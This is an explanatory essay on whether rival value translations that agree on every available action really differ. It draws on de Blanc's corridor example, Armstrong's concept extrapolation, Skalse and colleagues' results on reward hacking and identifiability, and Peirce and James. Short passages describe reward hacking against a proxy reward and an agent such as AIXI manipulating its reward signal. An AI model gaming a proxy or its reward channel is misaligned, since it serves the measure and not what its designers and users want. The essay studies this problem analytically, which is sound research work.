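# Whether rival value translations that agree on every available action differ at all

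## What is a value translation, and why can there be more than one?

A value translation restates values that belonged to an old picture of the world in terms of a new one. A person or machine needs one after learning that the world does not contain quite the kind of things they cared about. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that rested on a religious view of life lose their object, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit the new view. Something similar can happen to an agent in the technical sense, meaning anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, and in that case the problem can be stated exactly.

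An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, states and properties it uses to model the world. Its *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the usual setup. The agent has a world-model, which predicts what it will observe in each state and how its actions change the state. It also has beliefs about which state it is in, and it picks the plan with the highest expected utility. New evidence changes the beliefs but not the model. Levine notes in a footnote that real agents also revise the model itself, but sets that complication aside.

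An agent has an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new model of the world that no longer contains, or no longer clearly defines, the terms its values refer to. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that is taught classical physics and told to keep a region of space at a given temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum mechanical model, in which atoms are not clearly defined and may not appear at all. It still has the goal in memory but cannot use it to rank anything.

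An agent can avoid translating its values by defining utility over its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory explains them. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way and always maximizes the values on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may find ways to manipulate.

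Another way is to keep the old ontology. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), describes an imaginary agent that wants diamonds and can only conceive of universes made of classical atoms. The results of quantum experiments do not fit such a universe. The simplest explanation the agent can form is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. The agent then tries to produce diamonds in the outer universe that contains the computer. So an agent can refuse to translate, but its goal is then no longer about the world in which it acts.

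### The corridor with an extra square

De Blanc proposes translating the agent's values from its old ontology, O₀, to its new one, O₁. The utility function U assigns a number to each state in O₀. The agent needs a map, φ (phi), from each state in O₁ to its counterpart in O₀. The translated utility function, U∘φ ("U after φ"), gives each new state the utility of its old counterpart. When the counterpart is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each possible old state, and the agent averages their utilities using those probabilities as weights.

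The translation depends entirely on φ, the map from new states to old. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and to match the states of two nearly identical models almost perfectly one to one. To find φ, he also builds a map from old states to new and scores the pair by how well each model reproduces the other's predictions. He maps a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and maps the prediction back. The result should agree with the new model's direct prediction. He applies the same test in the opposite direction, and a similar test to predictions of what the agent will see. The score is the sum of all the mismatches, each calculated as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A search program adjusts both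 maps to make the total small.

The test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while every other square has utility 0. If it then discovers that the corridor has five squares, where should it stand?

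De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points. The runs ended at several local optima, and the best of them gave the map in the second column here.

| Square in the new model | Old counterpart under φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is one step short of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0 |
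| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The third column is U∘φ. It sends the agent to the right end, which de Blanc thinks most people would expect. The fourth column is a rival that he mentions before running the search and calls a stretch. The idea is that perhaps the agent should stop one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it had thought.

There is a case for the rival translation. The old corridor had four squares, so the goal square was both "the last square" and "the fourth square from the left". The utility function only assigned a 1 to that square, so it didn't distinguish between the two descriptions. Once a fifth square is added, they refer to different squares.

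De Blanc's method chooses the last square because of what the agent can see. A map that matched new square 4 with the old right end would predict that the agent sees the right end from there, but it actually sees neither end. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that actually happens, so the search can never settle on that map. But the method only finds the old state that best predicts how the new one will look and behave. A programmer who had wanted the agent exactly three steps from the left-hand wall would have written down the same U, and the method would have produced the wrong translation for them, even though it scored very well on prediction.

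The method also works easily here because the goal is at an end, which the agent's sensors can identify. Suppose the goal had been the old second square. Under the same φ, new square 2 would be worth 1 and new square 3 about one half, because φ splits square 3 between two old counterparts. The half reflects how evenly φ splits the square and is not evidence about what the agent cared for. It would be as reasonable to give square 3 full credit, or none.

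De Blanc also treats the agent's possible actions and sensory inputs as fixed features of its body, and he does not consider models that differ in them. One of the extensions he leaves to others is the case where someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors. In his framework, the agent can learn that the corridor is longer than it thought, but it cannot gain new abilities, such as a new way of moving through it.

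### How rivals multiply

When a theory changes, an old concept may have one successor or several. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the term *model splintering* for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he says that some old concepts have only one real successor. Inertial mass made sense only in a Newtonian universe, and he thinks there were not many ways to redefine it once relativity replaced Newton's theory. Temperature has more than one successor. "It feels hot today" could refer to the physicist's quantity, which is the rate at which energy changes with entropy, or to the sensation of heat, which belongs to neuroscience. Someone who had always valued warmth would have to say which of these they had meant, and might well have no answer.

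Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that partly tells us in advance which concepts will survive. They consider two agents that make identical predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with entirely different hidden variables. One agent can be certain that its concept is recoverable from the other's if and only if the two parts carry no further information about each other once the concept's value is known, and each part alone is enough to work out that value. Temperature meets both conditions for a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature and, given the temperature, distant chunks are independent. Any other model that fully explains how the chunks relate must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

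A goal that refers to such a concept therefore has at least one faithful translation, but only for the parts of the world about which the old and new models agree. Crises tend to come from the parts where the models disagree. For example, a gas that is hot at one end and cold at the other has no single temperature that one chunk could reveal, and the theorem doesn't determine what an agent that valued a warm gas should want there.

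The diamond maximizer is the standard example of an agent whose goal seemed too simple to go wrong. It is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Its inventors chose diamond because it seemed easy to define precisely, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, so the agent's first ontology treats a carbon atom as a basic object with no parts. The agent then learns that atoms have nuclei. The obvious translation is that "carbon" means a nucleus with six protons.

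But the agent also learns about neutrons, and finds that carbon comes in several isotopes, which have different numbers of neutrons. The common form has six. Carbon-14 has eight, which makes it somewhat heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The old ontology had a single label, "carbon", that didn't distinguish between isotopes, so a translation that counts carbon-14 diamonds and one that excludes them are both faithful to everything the agent used to believe. A companion page, Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, settles the question by stipulating that carbon means six protons and "any number of neutrons", which was possible only because whoever wrote the definition already knew about isotopes.

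Arbital makes the same point with a case where a decree is harder to accept. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts (a smaller frontal cortex, means-end reasoning, empathy) but lacks others, such as recursive language. Even if they knew every fact about the chimpanzee's brain, they would still have to decide whether it counts as a person when they redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities. That decision is a value judgement, even if it looks like clarifying a definition.

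The isotope question can also make no difference to the agent's choices for a long time. Suppose the agent can neither sort isotopes nor make them, and carbon-14 forms the same tiny share of all the carbon it can reach. Then the two translations' counts of diamond differ by a fixed proportion, so they rank plans in the same order. Under both, the best plan is to press as much carbon as possible into diamond. Humans are no longer in this situation. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Diamonds are forever?* reports that scientists from the Authority and the University of Bristol have made a diamond out of carbon-14 to serve as a very long-lived battery. One translation counts the carbon-14 in that object as diamond, and the other gives it no value.

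Armstrong gives a toy case with infinitely many rival translations. A machine earns one point for every red object in a collection. All the objects so far have been either red cubes, which are smooth and dark, or blue eggs, which are furry and glow. The machine then moves to a richer model that records colour, texture, shape and glow together. Armstrong calls a reward on the new features a *refactoring* of the old one if it gives the same score in every situation that the old model covered. Counting red objects is a refactoring. Counting smooth objects is another, because the red objects so far have been exactly the smooth ones. Any weighted mix of "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" is also a refactoring if the weights add up to one.

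The weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's mixes gives 1 point for being a cube, ½ for being smooth, ½ for being dark and −1 for being red. This penalizes the feature that the original reward was about, yet it still scores every past red cube at 1 and every past blue egg at 0, so no record of those objects could distinguish it from the original reward. But a new object, a dark red cube with fur, scores 1 by colour, 0 by texture and ½ by this mix.

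Armstrong's construction and de Blanc's leave room for choice in different places. De Blanc's φ assigns an old counterpart to every new state, so the only choice is which φ to use, and that choice determines the whole translation. Armstrong's construction requires a match only where an old counterpart exists and leaves everything else open.

Many of these rivals are absurd. "Count red objects, except for that one over there" is a refactoring too. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, raised a version of this worry about his bank balance. Perhaps he really wants it to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low from then on. Armstrong agreed that the possible extensions of a concept are always huge in number and always growing, but said this isn't true of the useful ones. If Filan's wishes were due to flip, there should be some sign of it in how he talks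 or acts, and without one it is fair to ignore the possibility. That seems right, and it rules out definitions with arbitrary exceptions. But it doesn't help us choose between colour and texture, because "count the red ones" and "count the smooth ones" are equally simple and have equally good records.

In Armstrong's account, the situations that arise in the world separate rival translations. He describes a program that learns to label images in which a zero sits above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but the program could use every curve of every digit as a feature, so there are hundreds. Which of them deserve attention depends on which features no longer appear together in later images. If the program meets a zero above a one, it has to determine whether the top or the bottom matters. If it never does, the question need not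 come up, and Armstrong generally advises settling such ambiguities as they arise.

An agent, however, can produce new cases itself. If the counting machine has a pot of red paint and a blue egg, its two simple rules disagree, because the egg is worth painting by the colour rule but not by the texture rule. Agreement about every object seen so far is therefore weaker than agreement about every action the agent can take. In de Blanc's corridor, the rival translations disagree because one sends the agent to the fifth square and the other to the fourth. If a locked door kept the agent out of both squares, the translations would agree on every available move. The same is true of the machine if it has no paint, and of the diamond maker if it can't sort isotopes. In each case, the agent has two translations of its values that seem to mean different things but never recommend different actions.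 Do such translations differ at all?

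## When do two translations agree on every available action?

We need to define agreement before we can ask whether such translations differ. Two translations can rank the same action highest but order the rest differently. They can also rank all certain outcomes the same way but rank some gambles differently. "Available" needs defining too, because an action can be possible without being in the agent's power, and it can be in the agent's power without the agent knowing it.

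We can illustrate all of this by adding a locked door to De Blanc's corridor. The agent has learned that there are five squares, but the door blocks the way from square 4 to square 5. The table lists five utility functions that rival translations might give the agent. A dash means that the value doesn't affect the example.

| Translation | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (behind the door) | What it shares with A on the first four squares |
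|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | The order of all lotteries |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | – | The order of the squares |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | The best square |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No strict conflict over squares |

### From the same favourite to the same gambles

The simplest kind of agreement is having the same best option. A and D both send the agent to square 4, so they produce the same behavior as long as it can get there. But if something blocks square 4, A sends the agent to square 3 and D sends it to square 1.

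C agrees with A more closely, because it puts all four squares in the same order. The agent will then pick the same square under either translation, whichever squares are free. Conversely, if two translations lead to the same choice between every two squares, they must put the squares in the same order. So the difference between sharing a favourite and sharing an order affects the agent's choices only if some squares are sometimes unavailable.

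An order contains no information about distances. C's 10 could be 4.1 or a million without changing any square's place in the list. Economists call utilities of this kind *ordinal*, and they are no use for comparing gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. A fair coin between outcomes worth 2 and 4 is worth 3 on average, which is better than a fair coin between outcomes worth 0 and 5, worth 2.5. If we raise the 5 to 10, the four outcomes keep their order, but the second coin is now worth 5 on average and is the better gamble.

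The same thing separates A from C. A *lottery* is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose the agent can choose between square 3 for certain and a lottery that gives square 1 or square 4 with equal probability. Under A, the lottery is worth 2.5 and square 3 is worth 3, so the agent takes square 3. Under C, the lottery is worth 5.5, and the agent takes it instead.

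The translations also differ in the odds that would make the agent indifferent. Under A, square 3 is as good as a lottery with a 2/3 chance of square 4 and a 1/3 chance of square 1. Under C, it is as good as a lottery with a 2/9 chance of square 4 and a 7/9 chance of square 1. If the chance of square 4 is between 2/9 and 2/3, the agent prefers square 3 under A and the lottery under C. In 1926, Frank Ramsey suggested measuring utility by such odds, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built a theory on the idea. Once the values of the best and worst outcomes are set, the odds at which the agent is indifferent determine the value of every outcome in between.

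Two utility functions therefore rank all lotteries alike only if one is a rescaled version of the other, u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive. Multiplying A by 10 and adding 7 gives 17, 27, 37 and 47 for the first four squares, and an agent with those utilities would take the same gambles. The scale and zero point are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A and B assign the same numbers to the first four squares, without any rescaling, so every lottery over those squares has the same expected utility under both. The agent can't enter any lottery with square 5 as a prize. A and B are therefore *choice-equivalent* over this option set (all the actions or plans open to the agent at the time), meaning that they lead to the same choices. When the door opens, the agent moves on to square 5 under A but stays in square 4 under B.

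Whether A and C are choice-equivalent depends on whether the agent's actions can have uncertain results. They are choice-equivalent if every step works every time and the agent has no coin to flip. An icy floor could be enough to change that, because even an agent that never gambles on purpose would then have to compare actions with uncertain results.

The last row of the table shows a different sort of agreement. Only square 4 matters in E, as in the rival de Blanc mentioned. A ranks square 3 above square 1, whereas E ranks them equally, so their orders don't match. But A and E are *never strictly opposed* on the squares, meaning that there is no pair where A ranks one strictly higher and E ranks the other strictly higher.

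Never being strictly opposed is a weaker condition than having the same order, but it guarantees that two translations share at least one best option in any finite menu. If they shared none, A's best option would beat E's under A and lose to it under E, which is the conflict we ruled out. An agent torn between the two can therefore always choose an option that is best under both. However, the relation is not transitive. A translation that values all squares equally is never strictly opposed to any other, including both A and A's exact reverse, which are opposed to each other.

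### Possible, in the agent's power, or known

Suppose the key to the door is in square 2, and the agent has never noticed it. Standing in square 5 is then physically possible and within the agent's power, since the agent could walk to square 2, take the key and go through the door. But the agent doesn't know about this option, so A and B still agree on every option it considers. If it had a complete list of what it could do, A would rank the trip to square 5 first and B would not.

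Without the key, the trip is possible only in the very wide sense that no law of nature forbids it. If "available" meant possible in this sense, the two translations of "diamond" that disagree about carbon-14 would never have agreed on every available action, because diamonds made of carbon-14 were physically possible long before anyone could make one. If two translations agree over a wide set of options, they must agree over any narrower set inside it, but not the other way round.

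An agent can believe in options that it doesn't have, so knowledge doesn't simply give the narrowest set of available actions. For example, an agent might think that a door painted on a wall is real. Two translations could then disagree about a plan that the agent takes seriously but could never carry out.

The most useful option set for comparing translations is the set of actions within the agent's power at a given time. Unlike the set of physically possible actions, it grows as the agent gains abilities, and it doesn't shrink just because the agent has overlooked something. Ignorance still affects what the agent will do, so it has to be considered separately.

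These distinctions have a formal version in machine learning. The counterpart of a utility function is a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step of behaviour. The agent adds these numbers up, usually giving later steps less weight. The *dynamics* give the probability of each outcome of each action in each state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a step impossible if the dynamics give it no chance of happening, and unreachable if no possible path from a starting state includes it. With the door locked, a step from square 4 to square 5 is impossible, while standing still in square 5 is possible but unreachable.

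They then find that knowing every preference a reward function produces between lotteries over whole paths would tell us the function, except for three kinds of change. Two of these are a change of scale and a mask, which is their term for any change to the rewards on unreachable steps. B's reward of 3 for square 5 differs from A's 5 only by a mask, as would a reward of −1,000.

The remaining change is *potential shaping*. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s). Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, subtract Φ(s) from its reward and add γΦ(s′), where γ is the discount that makes each later step count for less. The amount added on entering a state cancels with the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only the subtraction for the starting state remains. If all starting states have the same number, every path's total changes by the same amount, so two reward functions can differ greatly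 at each step and still give the same preferences among the available paths.

### Agreement on whole policies

An agent usually can't choose freely among lotteries over paths. It chooses a *policy*, a plan for what to do in every situation that may arise, and the dynamics determine which lottery it gets. A further kind of disagreement can therefore stay hidden.

Suppose Armstrong's counting machine gets its objects only from a lever, which drops a red cube or a blue egg with equal probability. One reward function gives a point for each cube and nothing for eggs, and another does the reverse. Every pull earns half a point on average under both, so they give every policy the same value. But they would rank the two options differently if the machine could choose between a cube and an egg.

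*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by scale, by potential shaping, and by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. The lever is an example of the last difference. The condition is for particular dynamics, so changing them can end the agreement.

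Skalse and Abate contrast this with merely having the same optimal policies, which is a much weaker condition. Whatever the dynamics, some reward functions share all their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. The only exception is a world with one state and two actions, where nothing is left to rank after the best action. An observer who sees only the paths that an optimal agent takes learns even less, because the rewards in places the agent never visits could be almost anything, as long as they don't make a detour worthwhile.

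### Why partial agreement rarely lasts

When an agent has a rich set of policies, two translations can hardly ever differ without being strictly opposed somewhere. There are therefore few cases in which the translations differ and the agent can still satisfy both.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) approach the question from a practical problem. People often train AI systems on a proxy, a reward function that only approximates what they want. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they strictly rank some two policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

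Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

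Letting the robot randomise is enough to make the pair hackable. Suppose it can toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. The proxy assigns this 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen 0, while the owner values the coin toss at 0.5 and the kitchen at 1. The same happens to A and E in the corridor. They have no conflict over squares, but A ranks square 3 above a fair coin toss between squares 1 and 4, and E ranks it below.

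Their theorem is that two reward functions rank a set of policies identically if three conditions hold. The set must contain an *open set*, which means roughly that the agent can start from some policy and adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction. The two functions must never be strictly opposed on that set, and neither can be *trivial*, meaning indifferent between all the policies.

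If an agent can toss a coin at the start and then stick to whichever policy it picks, a short proof shows that two never-opposed rewards order all policies the same way. The two rewards share a best policy and a worst one. For any other policy X, each reward has some chance of the best policy at which a gamble between best and worst is exactly as good as X. If the two chances differ, one reward ranks the gamble halfway between them above X and the other ranks it below, so the rewards are opposed, which contradicts the assumption. The chances must therefore match for every X, and so must the orders. With A and C, the chances for square 3 differ: they are 2/3 and 2/9. The gamble halfway between, with a 4/9 chance of the best policy, is worth 2⅓ under A and 5 under C, while square 3 is worth 3 under both.

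An agent whose policy looks only at its present state can't do this, because it would have to remember the coin. Skalse and colleagues cover such agents with a geometrical argument. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The value of a policy is then the sum of these visit counts weighted by the rewards, so policies of equal value lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards cross at some policy, there is a wedge between them where value rises under one reward and falls under the other. An open set has room around each policy in every direction, so the wedge contains a policy that the agent could follow, and the two rewards disagree about whether it is better than the policy at the crossing. They can avoid this disagreement only if the surfaces coincide.

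The theorem still applies if we exclude bad policies and consider only those close to optimal, however close, because the set of these policies also contains an open set. It also applies to policies that are nearly deterministic but leave a small chance of doing something else.

By this theorem, if the agent has a rich set of policies and neither of two rival value translations is indifferent to everything, the translations either rank all of its policies alike or conflict over some pair of them. But the theorem concerns a fixed environment in which the agent can reach every state, so it does not cover square 5. A and B satisfy it in the four open squares. Translations that rank every available policy alike can therefore still differ about what lies out of reach, or about things that the dynamics bundle together, like the cube and the egg.

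### Agents with finitely many policies

The middle position does exist if the agent has only a finite number of policies, for instance because it can't randomise. Skalse and colleagues argued that for every reward function there is then another, non-trivial one that never reverses its ranking of any two policies but still gives a different order.

We can find the partner by gradually changing the original reward into its exact negative. Every strict preference reverses along the way, and each must become a tie before it reverses. We stop when the first strict preference becomes a tie. Nothing has reversed yet, so the new reward isn't opposed to the old one, but it is indifferent where the old one had a preference. Starting from A, for example, we might reach a reward that no longer distinguishes square 1 from square 2.

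*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, makes a small correction to the original statement. The argument works only if some other preference remains after the first tie, which can't happen when the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. Suppose the agent can only choose square 1, square 4, or a fair coin between them. The coin always ranks between the two squares, so either square 4 comes first, square 1 comes first, or all three tie. Two nontrivial rewards then either agree completely or disagree completely. Under the corrected theorem, a partner exists for any finite set of policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line. The excluded case, which the paper regards as degenerate, doesn't affect the main result about open sets.

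Randomising doesn't always rule out the middle position either. If the agent can gamble at any odds between squares 1 and 3, but can only take square 4 outright, A and E never conflict. Both rank square 4 first, but A orders the gambles while E is indifferent between them. The agent has infinitely many options, but they don't leave room to move in every direction, so they contain no open set. Whether the middle position is possible therefore depends on which gambles the agent can make.

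### When the model is wrong

So far the values have varied while the dynamics stayed the same. In an ontological crisis, the agent also changes its model of the world, which can change its choices even if its values stay the same.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* deals with this case by keeping the reward function fixed and comparing two models of the dynamics. The pair is *exploitable* if the models rank some two policies in opposite ways. For example, an agent trained in a simulation might find a plan that works well there but badly in reality. The main result matches the theorem on rewards. On any set of policies that contains an open set, either the two models rank all policies the same way, or they rank some two policies in opposite ways, or all policies are equally good under one of the models.

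A policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the model, so the proof has to take another route. It compares how the two models' estimates of value change as the policy changes slightly. If some small change raises one estimate and lowers the other, the models conflict. If there is no such change anywhere in an open set of policies, the two estimates must rise and fall together among all policies, so both models rank all policies in the same order.

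The parallel does not hold for finite sets of policies, where a model is not guaranteed to have a partner that gives a different order without ever conflicting with it. The paper gives a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and the third earns it in only one of the states. Whatever the dynamics, the third policy ranks between the other two, so every model gives the same order. The paper leaves open whether any simple condition would settle the finite case.

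They also ask how bad the conflicts can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any action. Let ε be the size of conflict that we are willing to tolerate, so that we worry only if each model prefers a different policy by more than ε. The agent's effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. No conflict larger than ε can occur if this horizon is at most

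H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the error is one per cent and the tolerance is 1, the most that the agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Under the paper's simpler bound, the largest possible conflict grows about a hundredfold when the agent looks 100 steps ahead instead of 10.

If we compare two translations by watching what an agent does, a change in its choices after a crisis could be due entirely to its new model. A fair comparison has to evaluate both translations under the same model, and the result may depend on which model is used. For example, A and B agree under the model of an agent that hasn't noticed the key in square 2, but disagree under an accurate model.

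### How close is close enough?

All these definitions are strict. One trivial conflict over how to rank two terrible policies is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a conflict over behaviour the agent would never find as much as any other. A measure of how much two translations disagree would help.

The distance between two reward functions' raw numbers doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking, and a very small reward is numerically close to its negative, which reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore first remove the differences that don't affect the order of policies. They replace each reward function with a standard representative, which cancels out shaping and the shifting of reward between an action's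 possible results. They then rescale each representative to a standard size and measure the distance between them.

The resulting measures, called STARC metrics, are zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike. A small distance guarantees that an agent following one reward loses little by the standards of the other. A large distance guarantees that in some case it loses a lot. But the distance depends on the environment's dynamics. In a corridor that ends at the locked door, the distance between A and B is zero, however much would be at stake if the door opened.

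Another approach is to ask what we need the agreement for. Skalse and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, call this *ambiguity tolerance*. Let f be some source of data about a reward function, such as the choices it leads to, and let g be some task that we want to use the reward function for. The data suffice for the task if any two reward functions that give the same data also give the same result:

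if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The function f sorts all reward functions into groups whose members we can't tell apart using the data. The ambiguity within a group is harmless if g has the same value for every member.

In the corridor, if f is the order of the four open squares, it suffices for finding the best square but not for deciding about the fair coin, because A and C give the same order and different decisions. If f is the agent's favourite square, it doesn't suffice for finding the second best, as A and D show. If f contains every preference between lotteries over the four squares, it suffices for every decision on this side of the door but not for deciding whether to walk through it.

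Suppose we ask someone which of two squares is better, and they sometimes answer wrongly, more often when the values are close. In one standard model of such mistakes, a person with A's values would choose square 4 over square 3 about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with C's values would do so about 99.9 per cent of the time, so we could tell them apart after enough repetitions. If neither ever made a mistake, we would learn only that both prefer square 4. As Skalse and colleagues point out, we can learn about the distances between values from noisy comparisons in cases where perfect ones would give us only the order, although this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

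No such trick separates A from B while the door is locked. Their values for everything within reach are identical, so the mistakes would be identical too. Let f be everything the agent could choose, deliberately or by accident, in the four open squares. To find a difference between A and B, we need a task g that comes out differently for them, such as predicting what the agent would do if it had the key. The definition allows any g, but the mathematics doesn't settle whether this one should count when the agent has no key and no way of getting one.

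## Why think that a difference no choice can reveal is no difference?

A pragmatist would say that a difference no choice can reveal doesn't count, so A and B are the same translation as long as the agent can't get through the door.

1. Values exist to guide choice.
2. The choices that a value translation guides exhaust its content.
3. So choice-equivalent translations have the same content. They are one translation in two notations.

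The conclusion is the *decision-relevance criterion*: two translations differ only if some choice open to the agent would come out differently under them.

The first premise is easy to accept for an artificial agent. In the usual setup, the utility function is used only to compare plans. If we deleted it, the agent would still predict the world as well as before but would have no reason to do anything. People also use their values to judge things they can't affect, such as the conduct of the dead, but it is still plausible that we have values mainly because we have to act.

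The second premise needs more support. A map exists to guide travellers, yet it can be wrong about a valley that nobody will ever visit, so its content seems to cover more than the journeys it guides. The pragmatist has to either explain why values differ from maps in this respect or take the bolder position, as the founder of pragmatism did, that even maps have no such extra content.

### The diamond in the cushion

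Charles Peirce argues in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that we think because we are unsure what to do, even if we are only deciding whether to pay a fare with a nickel or five coppers. Thinking stops when we reach a belief, and a belief sets up a habit, or rule for how to act. If two beliefs produce the same habit, they are the same belief, just as a tune played in another key is the same tune.

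Peirce's rule for making an idea clear, the pragmatic maxim, is to ask which effects that could conceivably matter in practice we take a thing to have. Our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. He applies this to communion wine. Catholics hold that it is literally blood, although it keeps every property of wine that anyone could detect, and Protestants hold that it is blood only figuratively. Peirce thinks it is foolish of them to imagine that they disagree if they expect all the same sensible effects from the wine, in this life and the next.

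Peirce was writing about beliefs, but his argument seems to carry over to values and may even be stronger there. A belief about the unvisited valley appears to have a second job, which is to match the valley, and Peirce has to show that this comes to nothing more than guiding possible action. It is harder to see what "square 5 is worth 5" would have to match. (Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that it has to match those.)

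Peirce's best-known example is a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up. By "hard" we mean that many other substances won't scratch a thing, but this diamond was never pressed or put to a scratch test, so Peirce asks whether it was hard. He considers someone who calls it soft, or who holds that all hard bodies are soft until something touches them and then harden as the pressure rises. He concludes that "there would be no falsity in such modes of speech", though they would arrange the facts clumsily. He says that what would have happened in circumstances that never arise is not a question of fact.

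Suppose the door stays locked until someone dismantles the agent, just as Peirce's diamond stays in its cotton until it is destroyed. One observer says the agent valued square 5 more than square 4, as in translation A, and another says it valued square 5 less, as in B. By Peirce's reasoning about the diamond, neither observer has said anything false, since they have arranged the same facts in two ways.

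However, the same essay contains a much more generous test. A few pages before the diamond, Peirce says that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead us to act in any possible circumstances, "no matter how improbable they may be". He describes passing the time at a railway station by comparing routes he never expects to take. He ends up decided about how he would act, and he counts that as belief. By this test, A and B differ. Under A, the agent has a habit of going through the door if it ever opens, and under B it has a habit of staying where it is.

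The essay supports two versions of the criterion. The strict version counts only choices in the agent's option set, so it treats A and B as one translation. The wide version counts every choice the agent could possibly face, so it treats them as different. The wide version still treats A and "ten times A plus seven" as the same, because they agree on every choice that a new door could open. But it can't be used to dismiss a disagreement about square 5.

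Peirce comes close to admitting the tension. He imagines a critic asking why he cares about gems on the sea floor if only practical distinctions have meaning. He answers that it probably makes no difference whether we call a stone down there brilliant, "remembering always that that stone may be fished up tomorrow". That is a good reply about the stone, but it doesn't apply to a diamond that has burned, because no one can fish it up. Peirce later changed his mind about the diamond, so a defender of the strict criterion has to rely on the 1878 example without his support.

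### Going round the squirrel

Peirce's rule attracted little notice until the psychologist and philosopher William James took it up twenty years later. In *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), James uses it to test disputes by asking what practical difference it would make to anyone if one side rather than the other were right. If we can't find any, he says, the two views mean the same thing and the dispute is idle.

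James illustrates the test with an argument on a camping trip. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and a man on the far side walks round the tree to get a look at it. The squirrel moves round at the same speed, keeping the trunk between them. The man has gone round the tree, but the campers were evenly split on whether he had gone round the squirrel, and both sides asked James for the deciding vote. He told them that it depended on what they meant by "going round". If they meant being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man has gone round it. If they meant being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he hasn't, because the squirrel has kept its belly towards him all the time.

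"Going round" splits into two more precise concepts, much as "carbon" did after the discovery of isotopes. If a man circles a squirrel that sits still, he goes round it in both senses, so the campers had never needed to know which sense they were using. A few of them complained that James was quibbling and that they had meant plain English "round". They probably had, but they had never used that word to distinguish between the two senses.

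James could end the argument because nobody wanted anything that depended on the answer. Suppose instead that one camper had promised a dollar to anyone who could go round the squirrel. Whether he owed the dollar would then depend on which sense of "go round" applied, and pointing out that both parties are right in their own sense wouldn't help. James's method can show that a question is idle, or it can show which distinction someone has to draw, but in the second case it doesn't settle which sense to use.

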